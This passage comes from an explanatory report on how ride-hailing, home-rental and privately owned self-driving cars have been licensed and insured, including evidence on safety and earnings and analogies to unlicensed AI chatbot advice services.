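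California thus found a new way to tell private use of a car from commercial use. A driver can switch between the two in the same car several times in an evening, and the platform's time-stamped records show when. This works because the platform cannot easily arrange a ride without recording it. People who use a general-purpose chatbot on someone else's behalf leave no comparable record, because the AI provider sees only a conversation and may not know whose problem it concerns.

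The required amounts of insurance have remained open to negotiation. The 2014 law also required $1 million of uninsured-motorist cover while a passenger is in the car. This cover pays when the driver at fault in a crash has too little insurance or none. In 2025, in exchange for lower insurance costs, Uber and Lyft agreed to support a bill that lets their drivers bargain collectively (Bloomberg Government, *Uber, Lyft Drop Opposition to California Driver Union Bill*, 2025). Since January 2026 the minimum for uninsured-motorist cover has been $60,000 per person and $300,000 per incident (Wallack, *California bill slashes required UM/UIM coverage for TNCs like Uber and Lyft*, 2026).

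Uber had argued that insurance required by the state took 45% of a typical Los Angeles fare in May 2025. But the Assembly Committee on Insurance's *SB 371* (2025), which analysed an earlier version of the bill with limits of $50,000 and $100,000, cited claims data suggesting that about 40% of claims would exceed those limits. The committee's staff expected passengers' own insurers or the injured themselves to pay the rest. Riders probably pay less per trip, but those who are badly hurt may have to find the money elsewhere.

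### Barcelona and New York

In 2014 an association of Barcelona taxi drivers sued Uber over UberPop, a service on which people without professional licences drove their own cars. Uber presented itself as an online intermediary, which EU law would have protected from many national licensing rules. On 20 December 2017 the EU Court of Justice ruled that Uber provided a transport service. The court found that these drivers would not have offered rides without the app and that Uber had decisive influence over the terms, since it set the maximum fare, collected the money and could exclude drivers.

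The CPUC had used much the same reasoning four years earlier, but California created a new permit that private drivers could work under. The European ruling left each country free to apply its existing rules, and Spain required a licence to carry passengers for pay. A Madrid judge had already ordered UberPop to stop in December 2014, and Uber came back to Spain with drivers who held private-hire licences. Deciding that the platform provides the service therefore settles who must obey the rules, but legislators still have to choose those rules.

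Two years later the same court ruled that Airbnb, the home-rental site, was an intermediary, partly because hosts set their own prices and had other ways to find guests. If courts applied this test of control to AI, a company whose chatbot writes the advice would look more like Uber than Airbnb.

For short-term rentals, New York City left the duty to register with the individual host and made the booking platform enforce it. State law already barred most residents from renting out a whole apartment for less than 30 days, but inspectors had to find offenders one at a time, often after a neighbour complained. Under Local Law 18, which the city began to enforce in September 2023, anyone who offers shorter stays must register, live in the home, stay there during the visit and take no more than two paying guests. Booking sites must check the registration with the city before they process a payment,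 and face fines if they accept bookings for unregistered hosts.

Airbnb called the law a de facto ban and sued, but a judge dismissed the case that August. Short-term listings on the site fell by well over half within weeks. Some hosts switched to stays of 30 days or more, and others advertised on social media and smaller sites, where the city's check had less effect. The law works best against people who need a large platform to find customers and collect payment, as most hosts do, but a person who helps neighbours with court forms doesn't need one.

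### Growing first and changing the law afterwards

Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry, two American law professors, gave a general account of these fights in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (2017). They use the term for a business that makes changing the law a significant part of its plan. Such a company often enters a market where its legality is doubtful, grows until shutting it down would be unpopular, and then asks its customers to pressure politicians. The strategy suits firms with plenty of investors' money and a product that many voters use, but it is a poor one for a company that expects quick criminal penalties.

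Uber's record in California fits most of this. It kept carrying passengers after the order to stop, and by the time the commissioners voted, a ban would have taken a service away from hundreds of thousands of people. In June 2014 it emailed its users that the insurance bill was an attack on innovation, and the bill's requirements were loosened over the following weeks. Lyft fits less clearly. The commissioners praised it as the only one of these companies to accept that some overarching safety rules were needed.

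The objection to changing the law this way is that it rewards companies for ignoring it. San Francisco taxi drivers were paying about $9,500 a year for insurance that applied at all times. Their associations warned the commission that if a cheaper, less regulated service ran alongside taxis, drivers would move to it until no regulated industry was left.

Defenders of the apps argue that the old rules protected the taxi trade more than the public. A medallion costs a city almost nothing to issue, so a price of $1 million mostly reflects what its owner gains from the limit on other cabs, much as Stigler described in trucking. There was also evidence that taxis and limousines served some people badly. The commissioners mentioned Homobiles, a volunteer service in San Francisco for people who faced discrimination in other cars because of their gender or sexuality.

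This reply is strong against the cap on cabs but much weaker against the state's case in 2012. The state fined the companies that year for missing insurance, driver checks and drug tests, and they could have applied for charter-party permits, which were not limited in number. Lyft argued that the existing requirements would keep ridesharing out of the market, and full-time commercial insurance probably would have been too expensive for someone who drove a few hours a week. But that is a reason to adjust the insurance requirements, as the periods eventually did. Sofia Liu's family was harmed by the delay. Whether passengers and drivers gained overall depends on what happened to safety, prices and earnings, which economists have since measured.

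Breaking the rule first also worked for Uber because the commission could settle with a company able to buy a $1 million insurance policy and check thousands of drivers. An individual with a chatbot has neither the money to make such an offer nor enough users to put pressure on legislators. Uber had a new category of permit ten months after it was fined. Upsolve, which asked a court for permission before its volunteers started work, sued in 2022 and lost four years later.

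## What happened to quality, safety and incomes when entry was loosened

Uber records every trip, and many of its drivers have never held a taxi driver's licence, so economists can test whether looser entry made rides worse. They can run a similar test using websites that match homeowners with plumbers and pool builders, because some states license these trades and others do not.

### Licensed and unlicensed drivers on the same app

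New York City requires Uber drivers to hold an occupational licence. Applicants must pass a fingerprint check and take three courses, one of them 24 hours long, at a cost of at least $2,000. New Jersey requires no such licence, and drivers from both places may pick up passengers there. Uber's software mostly sends the nearest car, so New Jersey passengers get a licensed or unlicensed driver largely by chance.

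Hall, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Occupational Licensing of Uber Drivers*, used this overlap to compare the two groups. They also studied Houston, where a state law ended the city's licence for Uber drivers in May 2017, letting unlicensed drivers work alongside those already licensed. They measured quality by passengers' star ratings and safety by sensor data on driving, such as how often drivers braked hard. They found no consistent evidence that licensing improved either. Drivers who entered in Houston after the change matched the previously licensed ones on both measures, although the two groups differed markedly in age and experience.

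The gaps between licensed and unlicensed Uber drivers in New Jersey were small. An early draft by Hall and colleagues used data from about 1.5 million trips, a third of them by licensed drivers from New York. Licensed drivers received about 0.05 fewer stars than unlicensed ones, who averaged 4.77. About 7% of unlicensed drivers' braking was hard, 0.4 percentage points more than for licensed drivers. The draft also reported that licensing reduced the number of Uber drivers and raised base fares.

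New Jersey's licensed drivers braked more gently but got fewer stars. In Houston, an earlier analysis in Jason Hicks's 2022 doctoral dissertation found that licensed drivers got more stars but braked harder. In both places, the group that passengers rated higher braked harder, which weakens the case for using ratings in place of safety checks.

The US Labor Department's research clearinghouse, CLEAR (unrelated to the regulators' association of the same name), reviewed the dissertation in May 2026 in *Essays on historical and contemporary occupational licensing in the United States*. It rated the causal evidence for New Jersey as low because Hicks had adjusted only for drivers' age and sex. It gave the Houston evidence the same rating because the two groups there differed too much in experience for an adjustment to work. The August 2026 paper adds a statistical method meant to separate the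 effect of the licence from such differences, and its conclusion still holds.

Jonathan Hall, the first author, worked for Uber when the research began, though co-authors Hicks and Morris Kleiner were not under contract to the company. A bigger limitation is that every driver in the data had already passed Uber's checks. The study compares drivers who had both a city licence and Uber's screening with drivers who had only the screening, so it can't show what would happen if nobody screened the drivers.

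### Licences, reviews and prices in home repair

Customers who hire through a platform seem to pay little attention to licences. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024) studied a large home-improvement website, using more than a million requests that customers posted in 2015, according to *Research*, an article in the building magazine JLC. Reviews affected customers' choice of professional more than platform-verified licences did. Some evidence suggests that customers treat the two as substitutes, so a licence matters less when a professional has good reviews.

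Farronato and colleagues found less competition and higher prices where state rules were stricter. Customers there were no more satisfied, judging by their ratings and whether they used the platform again. But satisfaction is a weak measure of quality when customers can't see the faults in the work. A homeowner can't see a badly earthed wire behind a tiled wall, and may have sold the house before the wire causes a fire.

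Reviews also miss customers who never find anyone to hire. Blair and Fisher (2022), in *Does Occupational Licensing Reduce Value Creation on Digital Platforms?*, measured this on HomeAdvisor, a site that offers each customer's request to local tradespeople as a sales lead. Their data covered 21 million requests and included whether the state required a licence for each task. Colorado, for example, requires one to install a water heater but not to clear a blocked drain.

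After New Jersey began to license pool contractors in 2019, the share of pool requests that any contractor accepted fell by 10.2 percentage points, or 16%, relative to other states. A second comparison used neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state border where only one state licensed a task. The licence cut the share of accepted requests by 13.9 points, or 25%, from roughly 56 in every 100 to 42. Respondents to a survey of 1,200 service providers had predicted that a licence would raise the share.

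Blair and Fisher used the number of customer searches to estimate who gained and lost. If a licence made hiring through the site more valuable, more people would search for help with licensed tasks. The number of searches barely changed, so the estimated gain to customers was about zero. Service providers' surplus, which is what they earn beyond the least they would accept for the work, fell by 36.8%, and the platform's surplus fell by 27.8%.

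The inference about customers depends on what they know, because someone who doesn't realise that a task needs a licence, or that fewer people will respond, has no reason to change how much they search, whether the licence helps or harms them. For most requests, Blair and Fisher also could not see what happened after a tradesperson accepted, so they could not judge the work. Fisher worked for Angi, which owns the site.

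Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas studied licensing more broadly in the United States by comparing occupations that some states license and others do not. They concluded that licensing reduces the total value an occupation creates for its workers and customers by about 12%. Workers bear about 70% of the loss, because higher wages do not fully make up for the required training. Customers were willing to pay more for licensed work, enough to offset about 80% of the rise in price. This suggests that customers see some improvement from licensing, a more favorable result than the platform studies found.

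All of this evidence comes from occupations that some governments license and others do not. Every American state licenses doctors and lawyers, so researchers cannot compare states that license them with states that don't. Mistakes in those professions can also kill a patient or lose a tenant their home. For both reasons, a finding that pool contractors do not need a licence is little guide to whether surgeons do.

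### What riders gained

Riders gained a great deal from looser entry. Jonathan D. Hall of the University of Alabama (not the former Uber economist) reviews the research in *Ride-hailing and Urban Transportation* (2026). In 2016, Peter Cohen and co-authors estimated that UberX riders gained $1.60 in benefit, beyond the fare, for every dollar they spent. For example, a rider who pays $10 for a trip worth $26 to them gains $16. The estimated nationwide gain was about $6.8 billion in 2015.

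The estimate relies on surge pricing, which raises fares when cars are scarce. The economists looked at how many riders declined a ride as the quoted price rose, and from that estimated how much the rest would have paid. This measures the value of having UberX available at a given moment, but leaves out any harm to other people, such as traffic or crashes.

Part of the gain came from using cars more efficiently. The Princeton economists Cramer and Krueger attributed this to Uber's flexible supply of drivers and changing prices, and to inefficient regulations that held taxis back. By 2022 ride-hailing made up 0.4% of all trips Americans took, nearly eight times the share of taxis and limousines.

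Riders in Vancouver had few taxis and no Uber while officials kept entry closed. In 2012 British Columbia's transport regulator told Uber that it counted as a limousine company and had to charge at least $75 a trip. Uber and its competitors stayed out until January 2020. According to *VancUber* (Cairncross, Hall and Palsson, 2024), the city had 9.4 taxis for every 10,000 people in 2012, compared with 18 in Toronto and 27 in Montreal. It issued taxi licences for 522 Canadian dollars, and holders could sell full access to one for about 800,000. Illegal ride services, run mostly in Chinese, filled a little of the gap, and one said it served 10,000 people a month.

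### Road deaths

More cheap rides can make roads safer by replacing some drunk driving, or more dangerous by replacing some bus trips and adding the miles drivers cover between passengers. Two teams of economists used the same federal records of fatal crashes and reached opposite conclusions.

| | Barrios and colleagues | Anderson and Davis |
|---|---|---|
| How they measured ride-hailing | The date when the first service launched in each city | Uber trips in and around each neighbourhood, month by month |
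| Places left out | None by design | New York City and Seattle |
| All road deaths | Up about 3% | Down 4.0% |
| Deaths involving alcohol | No fall, possibly a small rise | Down 6.1% |
| Likely cause | More cars and more miles driven | Fewer people driving after drinking |

*The Cost of Convenience* (Barrios, Hochberg and Yi, 2020) used data through 2016 to compare the change in traffic deaths in American cities after ride-hailing arrived with the change in cities it had not yet reached. Deaths rose among pedestrians and cyclists as well as people in cars. Congestion and time lost in traffic increased, and new car registrations rose by about 3%. The crash records don't identify ride-hailing cars, so these results are for each city as a whole and don't show how well Uber's drivers drive.

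Anderson and Davis (2021), in *Uber and Alcohol-Related Traffic Fatalities*, obtained Uber's own trip counts for July 2012 to January 2017. They found that launch dates explained less than 3% of the variation in Uber use between neighbourhoods and months. A study based on launch dates would treat two cities alike if Uber launched in both on the same day, even if a year later one had 50,000 trips a day and the other 500. With trip counts, their estimates of Uber's effect on traffic deaths were consistently negative. When they repeated the analysis with launch dates, they got eight estimates, some positive and some negative, and none was statistically significant.

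This explains much of the conflict, but Barrios and colleagues had anticipated part of it. They also measured use by Google searches for "Uber" and "Lyft", and deaths still rose with searches. Searches are a cruder measure than trips, since people also look up a company that is in the news.

The two studies also cover different places, so both could be partly right. Barrios and colleagues found the increase mainly in large cities where many people already used public transport. A ride there is more likely to replace a train journey than a drunk drive home. Anderson and Davis had no data for New York, the clearest case of such a city. Uber left out New York and Seattle because both publish detailed trip data, which would have let the researchers work out the true numbers behind Uber's scaled figures.

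The more favourable result calls for some caution because Uber decided what data to release, and because trips may have grown fastest in places where drunk driving was already falling for other reasons. Anderson and Davis tested the second possibility by comparing neighbourhoods within the same state and month, so that a new state drunk-driving law would not distort the result. The fall in traffic deaths was also larger at night and at weekends, when most drunk driving happens, although some estimates for those hours alone were not statistically significant. A later version of the paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Uber and Traffic Fatalities* (2023), puts the overall fall at 5.4% in areas where Uber operates.

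Researchers all have trouble choosing comparison cities, because UberX or Lyft reached 46 of the 50 largest metropolitan areas in the United States and Canada within 22 months. A study of the effects in 2015 has to compare New York and Los Angeles with places such as Buffalo and Iowa City. Cairncross and colleagues tried to avoid this by using Vancouver, a large city without ride-hailing, but their estimate for deaths ranged from a fall of 31% to a rise of 199%. They dismissed their figure for 2017 because it implied that ride-hailing cars were more than fifteen times as dangerous per mile as other traffic.

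They also collected 12 studies of road deaths, with results ranging from a 25.3% fall to a 3.3% rise. The average was a 5.4% fall, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. In the version published in 2025, Cairncross and colleagues still describe the average effect across the literature as near zero. Since Anderson and Davis have the best measure of use, a modest fall in deaths seems somewhat more likely than a rise, at least outside the big public-transport cities. None of these studies isolates the effect of licensing, though, and letting more licensed taxis onto the road might have changed deaths by much the same amount.

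### Drivers' earnings and the price of a medallion

Taxi drivers lost income, though less than many had feared. Thor Berger, Chinchih Chen and Carl Benedikt Frey compared American cities that Uber reached at different times and found that taxi drivers' earnings fell by about 10% relative to those in cities without Uber. They found no fall in the number of taxi jobs.

People who owned the right to operate a cab lost much more. Suppose a New York medallion earns its owner $50,000 a year more than the same cab would earn if anyone could run one. Buyers who want a 5% return will pay $1 million for it. If competition cuts the extra income to $10,000, the price falls to $200,000.

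New York taxi permit prices fell by about that much in the five years or so after their peak. Ride-hailing was one cause, but easy loans had also pushed prices beyond what fares could support. Some of the owners who lost money were investors with many cabs, and others were drivers who had borrowed heavily to buy their own. In 2021 the city agreed to guarantee reduced loans for owners in debt. Economists would call much of the lost value a transfer from permit owners to riders, who had faced higher fares and longer waits while permits were scarce. Drivers who had paid the market price for a permit the city had sold as scarce still took the loss.

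New drivers gained from not having to buy or rent a medallion. To test this, Joshua Angrist, Sydney Caldwell and Jonathan Hall, the former Uber economist, offered randomly chosen Uber drivers in Boston a lease like a taxi driver's, with a fixed weekly payment and no commission on fares. If Uber normally takes 25% and the lease costs $110, a driver who collects more than $440 a week earns more with the lease. Many drivers who would have earned more still refused it. The economists concluded that drivers gain considerably from being able to work without a lease, an arrangement that suits people who don't know in advance how much they will drive.

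Many drivers value flexible hours. One study in Hall's review estimates that the median Uber driver gets more than twice the benefit they would get from a job with fixed hours. But open entry makes it hard to raise drivers' pay. Suppose 100 drivers share $3,000 an hour in fares, or $30 each. If fares rise by 20% and passengers take just as many rides, the total rises to $3,600. Once another 20 drivers log in, each driver is back to $30 and spends more time waiting. Research on actual fare increases found much the same pattern, with hourly earnings roughly unchanged.

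In 2019 New York City set a pay floor for ride-hailing drivers of $17.22 an hour after expenses, averaged across drivers. Early evidence showed that drivers' earnings rose by about 9%, or $340 million in total for the year, while passengers' waits got shorter. Uber and Lyft also stopped accepting new drivers and limited how many could log in when demand was low. In effect, the rule raised pay by leading the platforms to restrict entry again, and this time they decided whom to keep out.

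### Open entry for drivers, two large platforms

Almost anyone with a suitable car could become a driver, but very few companies succeeded as platforms. According to the early draft by Hall and colleagues, Uber arranged between 84% and 87% of American ride-hailing trips in 2016. Lyft, its largest competitor, had bookings worth 6% of Uber's in 2015 and 14% in 2016. SideCar, the third company that California fined in 2012, closed at the end of 2015, and the American market became a contest between Uber and Lyft.

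Riders prefer the app with the shortest wait, and drivers prefer the one with the most requests, so a big platform attracts more of both. Hall points out that this advantage is weaker than it looks because drivers often use several apps and riders can switch easily, which may help explain why Lyft survived. Some economists have proposed capping the dollar amount a platform may keep from each fare. The platform could then earn more only by arranging more trips. A percentage cap would work less well because the platform could keep more per trip by raising fares.

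One-person services that use AI could follow a similar path. Thousands of people could offer help with contracts or tax returns while depending on two or three AI providers, which could raise their prices or copy the best services. A model's mistake could also harm more people than one driver's bad habits, because if the model misreads an eviction deadline, every service built on it may repeat the error.

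### When the customer cannot see the mistake

A passenger notices a frightening driver at once and can leave a bad rating. A tenant who follows bad legal advice may lose the case and assume that the landlord was right. If a chatbot wrongly reassures a patient about a mole, the patient may not learn of the mistake for years, if at all. Economists call services like legal and medical advice credence goods, because customers have to take their quality on trust even after buying them.

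Suppose Rosa's website, from the earlier example, advises 500 tenants on their eviction notices and gives 25 of them wrong advice. If one in five of those 25 learns of the mistake and complains, there are five complaints and 99% of customers seem satisfied. A better site that gives only five tenants wrong advice would have one complaint and 99.8% satisfaction. Rosa's site makes five times as many mistakes, but a tenant comparing the two scores would hardly notice the difference.

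Even for rides, star ratings carry little information. Passengers gave five stars on nearly 86% of rated trips in the United States between 2012 and early 2017, and one star on fewer than 2%. Ratings may still help with the parts of a legal or medical service that customers can judge, such as promptness and clarity. But a polite, confident chatbot would rate well on both even if its advice were wrong.

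The braking data are a better model for AI services than the star ratings, because they record what the driver did without asking the passenger. A chatbot's conversations can provide a similar record, and a lawyer could check a sample of them. If Rosa's site gets 25 of 500 cases wrong, a random sample of 50 will include at least one mistake more than 90% of the time. Getting the record is difficult when no platform connects the helper and the client.

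The home repair finding that probably carries over best is the one about people who can't find a provider. Without an unlicensed helper, South Carolina tenants who face eviction and have no lawyer would usually go to court alone, so a service that makes some mistakes could still leave them better off. Whether it does depends on how often it is wrong and how much its mistakes harm them, which can't be determined from customer ratings or from the studies of drivers and pool contractors.

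## Self-driving cars that individuals own

Ride-hailing made it easy for private drivers to carry strangers, but a car earned money only while someone drove it. The owner of a self-driving car could send it out to collect fares during the working day or overnight, and might never meet a passenger.

### What is left for the owner to do

Regulators grade self-driving cars on a scale from SAE International, an engineering body. At Level 2, the software steers and brakes while the driver watches the road. At Level 3, the driver can stop watching but must stay in the driver's seat, ready to take over if the car alerts them. A Level 4 car can drive with nobody at the wheel within the areas or conditions its maker has set, and a Level 5 car could do so anywhere.

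Someone who offers rides in their own Level 4 car is more like the investors who bought New York taxi medallions and rented out the cabs than like an Uber driver. An Uber driver drives, keeps a clean record, looks after the car, helps a passenger who falls ill and decides when to work. At Level 4, the manufacturer's software drives, a platform can find the passengers, and remote staff can answer their calls. The owner keeps the car clean, charged and insured and decides when to make it available.

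Most of the checks that California required of ride-hailing platforms concern the driver. Without a driver, the annual inspection and insurance requirements remain, but neither tests the software. Because the owner doesn't have to drive, someone with ten cars could have them all on the road at once, in effect running a taxi company with no staff.

### The fleets on the road in late 2026

Until now, companies have owned almost all the cars that carry passengers without a driver. The largest American operator is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), a law review article by the American law professors Smith and Wansley, reports that Waymo provided more than 400,000 trips a week. By November it was providing more than half a million, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

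Fortune also reports Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, in which its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That distance is still too short for a firm comparison of deaths. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so average drivers would have had only about three over the same distance.

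The fleet has also made mistakes that a careful human would not. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide. By the end of the month it had issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

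The safety figures come from cars that one company owns, services and replaces. A privately owned car could run equally good software and still be less safe if its owner neglected the sensors or kept it too long. Smith and Wansley note that the average vehicle in the United States is more than 12 years old, and they expect robotaxi fleets to stay much newer.

### Texas licenses the commercial trip

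Since 28 May 2026, a company that carries passengers or goods in Texas without a human driver "in furtherance of a commercial enterprise" has needed an authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV). Under TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, an individually owned car in personal use does not need one.

The authorization is free, does not expire and requires no state test of how well the car drives. The applicant acknowledges in writing that the car can obey traffic law, carries a recording device, complies with federal law and can bring itself to a safe state if the system fails. The car must also have a Texas registration and at least the legal minimum of liability insurance. The applicant also certifies that the state's Department of Public Safety has a plan for how ambulance crews and firefighters should deal with the car.

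Someone with a single car could fill in that form, although an owner who cannot inspect the software would have to rely on the manufacturer for most of the answers. It is less clear whether the owner or the platform should apply when a private car serves strangers. The easiest solution would be for the platform to hold the authorization and add owners' cars to the list of active vehicles that each holder keeps. That would closely resemble the permit California created for Uber and Lyft.

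TxDMV can suspend, restrict or revoke an authorization if the cars endanger the public, but it is unlikely to act unless someone could be seriously injured or killed. The holder first gets notice and time to correct the problem. After a final decision, the holder can request a hearing, and if it doesn't happen within 60 days, the authorization immediately takes effect again.

These powers apply only to companies that need an authorization. If a software fault made one model of car run red lights, TxDMV could suspend robotaxis of that model but not privately owned cars, which need no authorization. Police could still enforce traffic law against the private cars, and the federal safety regulator could seek a recall. The car is just as dangerous to a cyclist whoever owns it, so the exemption for personal use is harder to justify for a faulty car than for a home remedy.

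### California's permits assume a fleet

In California, a manufacturer first needs a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). To carry passengers, it then needs a charter-party carrier permit from the CPUC and authorization under one of the commission's programmes for autonomous vehicles. These decisions can take months, even for a company with a permit team. Waymo filed a request to expand in January 2026, and the approval took effect on 14 August (CPUC, 2026). The approval also covered a larger area in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to CBS News' *Waymo approved to start rides in Sacramento, San Diego* (2026).

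An individual owner cannot get this permission. The CPUC's *Order Instituting Rulemaking* (2025) explains that the commission designed its driverless permits for carriers that own and operate their fleets, and that the carrier must also hold the manufacturer's permit from the DMV. The general rules for charter carriers require each car to belong to the carrier or be leased to it. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a commissioner's proposal, notes that companies have needed a formal exemption even to use cars owned by their parent company.

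A transportation network company faces the opposite restriction, because it may not own the cars on its platform. An individual's driverless car therefore fits neither category, since it has no driver to work under the platform's permit and no carrier owns it. A platform might lease the car from its owner each evening, but it would still need the manufacturer's permit, so only the car's maker could easily do this.

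The commission knows about the gap. In August 2025 it opened a proceeding, R.25-08-013, on passenger service in autonomous vehicles, and the scope includes personally owned cars (CPUC, 2025). In the opening order, the commission asked to what extent such cars should be allowed to carry passengers, whether they need their own permit category, and whether a platform that dispatches them should report data under the driverless rules, the ride-hailing rules or both.

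Those questions remain open. The commission divided the proceeding into tracks, and Baker's proposal of 4 September 2026 covers airports, exemptions, permit reinstatement, changes to operating areas and purpose-built cars without ordinary controls. The only Track One issue it leaves for a later decision is the transport of unaccompanied minors, so personally owned cars seem to belong to a later track.

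The commissioners appear to have adopted Track 1A. *California Lets Robotaxi Services Serve Airports* (Hale, 2026) reports that in December 2026 they voted 5–0 to drop the commission's own approval step for robotaxi service at airports. *加州机场放开自动驾驶接送，第一次坐要注意啥？* (驾驶美学, 2026), an AI-generated guide for travellers from a Chinese account, dates the vote to 3 December. It adds that Tesla has no driverless permit from the commission and uses human safety drivers for its rides at San José's airport.

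Owners in California can already earn money from cars that do much of the driving, provided they stay in the driver's seat. State law does not count Level 2 cars as autonomous, and the commission's rules do not forbid Uber or Lyft drivers from using them. In its 2025 order, the commission asked whether such drivers should need extra training or insurance, or a passenger's consent. In a filing to the commission, Tesla (2026) agreed with Lyft that Level 2 cars on ride-hailing platforms should stay outside the driverless programmes. This keeps a driver whom the platform has checked responsible for watching the road, but that driver may pay less attention as the software improves.

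### Nevada limits the number of cars

Few licensing laws limit scale, but Nevada has set a limit for Tesla. In June 2026 the company asked the state's transport authority to let it run up to 5,000 driverless cars around Las Vegas in the first year and serve two airports. An interim order on 27 July lets Tesla run ten cars, only along the Las Vegas Strip and on roads with speed limits of 45 miles per hour or less (Popa, 2026, *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10*).

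The order also bars pick-ups at or near the main airport until the airport operator and other authorities agree to them. Tesla must tell riders before each trip that the car is driverless, provide "appropriate human supervision", and report any crash or system failure within five working days. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, already runs about 50 cars in the city.

A ten-car cap lets an inspector look at every car and limits how many people a software fault can harm before someone notices. If Tesla let private owners join its service in Las Vegas, their cars would presumably count towards the cap. But a cap that outlasts the trial could become another medallion system.

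### Tesla's terms for the Cybercab

On 13 November 2026 Tesla began inviting selected customers to buy the Cybercab, a two-seat car without a steering wheel or pedals. It costs $29,990, plus a required subscription of $299 a month. According to Claims Journal's *Tesla Invites Select Customers to Buy Cybercab for Personal Use* (2026), a Reuters report, the car will drive itself in the same places as Tesla's robotaxis.

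*Tesla Cybercab Orders Open At $29,990. Subscription Is Mandatory* (Potter, 2026) lists eight supported cities in Texas and Florida, with the first deliveries due in Austin in December. Buyers pay a nonrefundable $1,000 deposit. The federal safety regulator is examining how Tesla certified that a car without manual controls meets safety standards that generally assume a car has them.

*Tesla's Cybercab* (Muller, 2026) describes the restrictions in the car's sales agreements, which Axios obtained. An owner may not sell the car without Tesla's permission. The penalty is at least $50,000, more than the car costs, and Tesla can disable the car remotely. The owner also may not use it for ride-hailing or delivery without Tesla's authorization. According to 新浪汽车's *特斯拉Cybercab个人购车设使用限制 且暂禁商业用途* (2026), a Chinese newswire report, the ban also covers renting the car out and adding it to Tesla's own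 robotaxi network.

For an owner in Austin, the contract is often stricter than the state:

| What the owner wants to do | Texas authorization | Tesla's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Ride to work | Not needed | Allowed inside Tesla's service area, with a paid subscription |
| Send the empty car to collect a sister, free of charge | Not needed | Restricted unless Tesla approves |
| Send the car to carry strangers for fares | Needed, by the owner or the platform | Banned without Tesla's authorization |
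| Rent the car to a neighbour for a day | Unclear, because the neighbour's own trip is personal | Banned without Tesla's authorization |
| Sell the car to another household | Not needed | Needs Tesla's permission |

Licensing laws have always left people free to do favours such as collecting a sister from the airport, but if they use their own self-driving car, a private company can refuse to allow it.

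In *Master Plan, Part Deux* (2016), a post on Tesla's website, chief executive Elon Musk wrote that owners would be able to add their cars to a shared fleet and earn money while they were at work or on holiday. In a 2019 presentation to investors, Tesla estimated that a robotaxi could make a gross profit of about $30,000 a year, and Musk predicted a million robotaxis on the road by 2020. Musk now says that almost all Cybercabs will stay in Tesla's own fleet, according to *Tesla wants you to ride its Cybercab, not own one* (Mehrotra, 2026).

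The reason for the change is financial. If a car could earn $30,000 a year, a company that sold it for $29,990 would give up about that much in profit every year. Tesla might still want owners to join later, because they would pay for the cars and could add supply at busy times.

Owners would have good reason to accept. Potter calculates that a Cybercab costs about $65,600 over ten years with the subscription, or $18 a day. If each paid trip left the owner $3 after electricity, cleaning, insurance and the platform's share, six trips a day would cover the cost. Many people who would never drive for Uber might send out an idle car on those terms.

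### A contract that works like a licence

Tesla's terms include most of the conditions a state puts in a licence. They require permission before anyone runs a commercial service, limit where the car may operate, stop the owner from transferring it freely, and allow for suspension. The subscription also includes routine maintenance, such as new tyres, so Tesla can set a standard of upkeep that a regulator would otherwise have to inspect for.

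The contract is also easier to enforce than most licences. Tesla can switch off any car that breaks its rules, whereas the inspector in the earlier example had no way to stop the 800 taxis that went unvisited. A state that wanted to prevent unlicensed robotaxi services might therefore find it simplest to require every manufacturer to be able to switch off its cars in this way.

But Tesla does not write its terms to protect the public. It runs its own robotaxi service, so it has a conflict of interest when it decides whether owners may carry passengers in competition with it. An authorization holder in Texas can ask for a hearing, but none of the reported terms gives a Cybercab owner a similar right. A person injured by the car is not a party to the contract and generally could not enforce its limits.

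Tesla can also lift its ban on ride-hailing by owners at any time. A software update could do this for every owner on the same day, and a regulator that had relied on the ban might find thousands of new commercial cars on the road. Texas would then need to know who held the authorization for them.

The car's maker loses this control if someone else supplies the software. Smith and Wansley mention that kits could let owners convert an ordinary car to drive itself. A kit maker might have no robotaxi business to protect and no interest in stopping customers from carrying passengers. For those cars, a state could not rely on a manufacturer's contract and would need a law that applied to the owner, the kit maker or the platform.

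### When an owner's car hits someone

Tesla requires Cybercab owners to buy their own insurance even though Tesla's software does all the driving. Muller reports that it is unclear which insurers will cover such cars and how Tesla and the owner would divide liability for a crash. Scott (2026) reports in *Roamly Targets Tesla* that at least one insurer, Roamly, is offering a policy for Cybercab owners.

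Suppose a Cybercab on a private trip in Austin hits a cyclist, who needs $500,000 of medical care. The cyclist could sue the owner, but would normally have to show that the owner was careless. An owner who was reading in the passenger seat, and whose car Tesla maintained, may have done nothing wrong. The owner's liability insurance pays only what the owner legally owes, which could be nothing. Even if the owner were at fault, a policy with the Texas minimum coverage would pay at most $30,000 for one person's injuries.

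The cyclist could instead sue Tesla for making a defective product, but proving the defect would take expensive experts and driving data that Tesla controls. A lawyer might take a case worth half a million dollars, but probably not one over a broken wrist. Waymo owns and operates its cars and developed their software, so a cyclist hit by one has a single defendant, which can afford to pay. California also requires manufacturers of autonomous cars to show that they can pay $5 million in damages.

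If the Cybercab were carrying a paying passenger, the cyclist might be able to claim from a third company. Ride-hailing insurance periods begin when a driver logs in. A driverless car has nobody to log in, but a platform could easily record when the owner made the car available.

Before privately owned self-driving cars went on sale, Britain decided who would pay accident victims first. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim and can then claim from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The victim does not have to prove a software fault. Any dispute over the software is between the insurer and the manufacturer, which can afford to argue it, although owners may pay higher premiums if insurers find it hard to recover their money. An American state could adopt the same rule without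 first deciding whether owners need a licence.

### Britain's permit for passenger services

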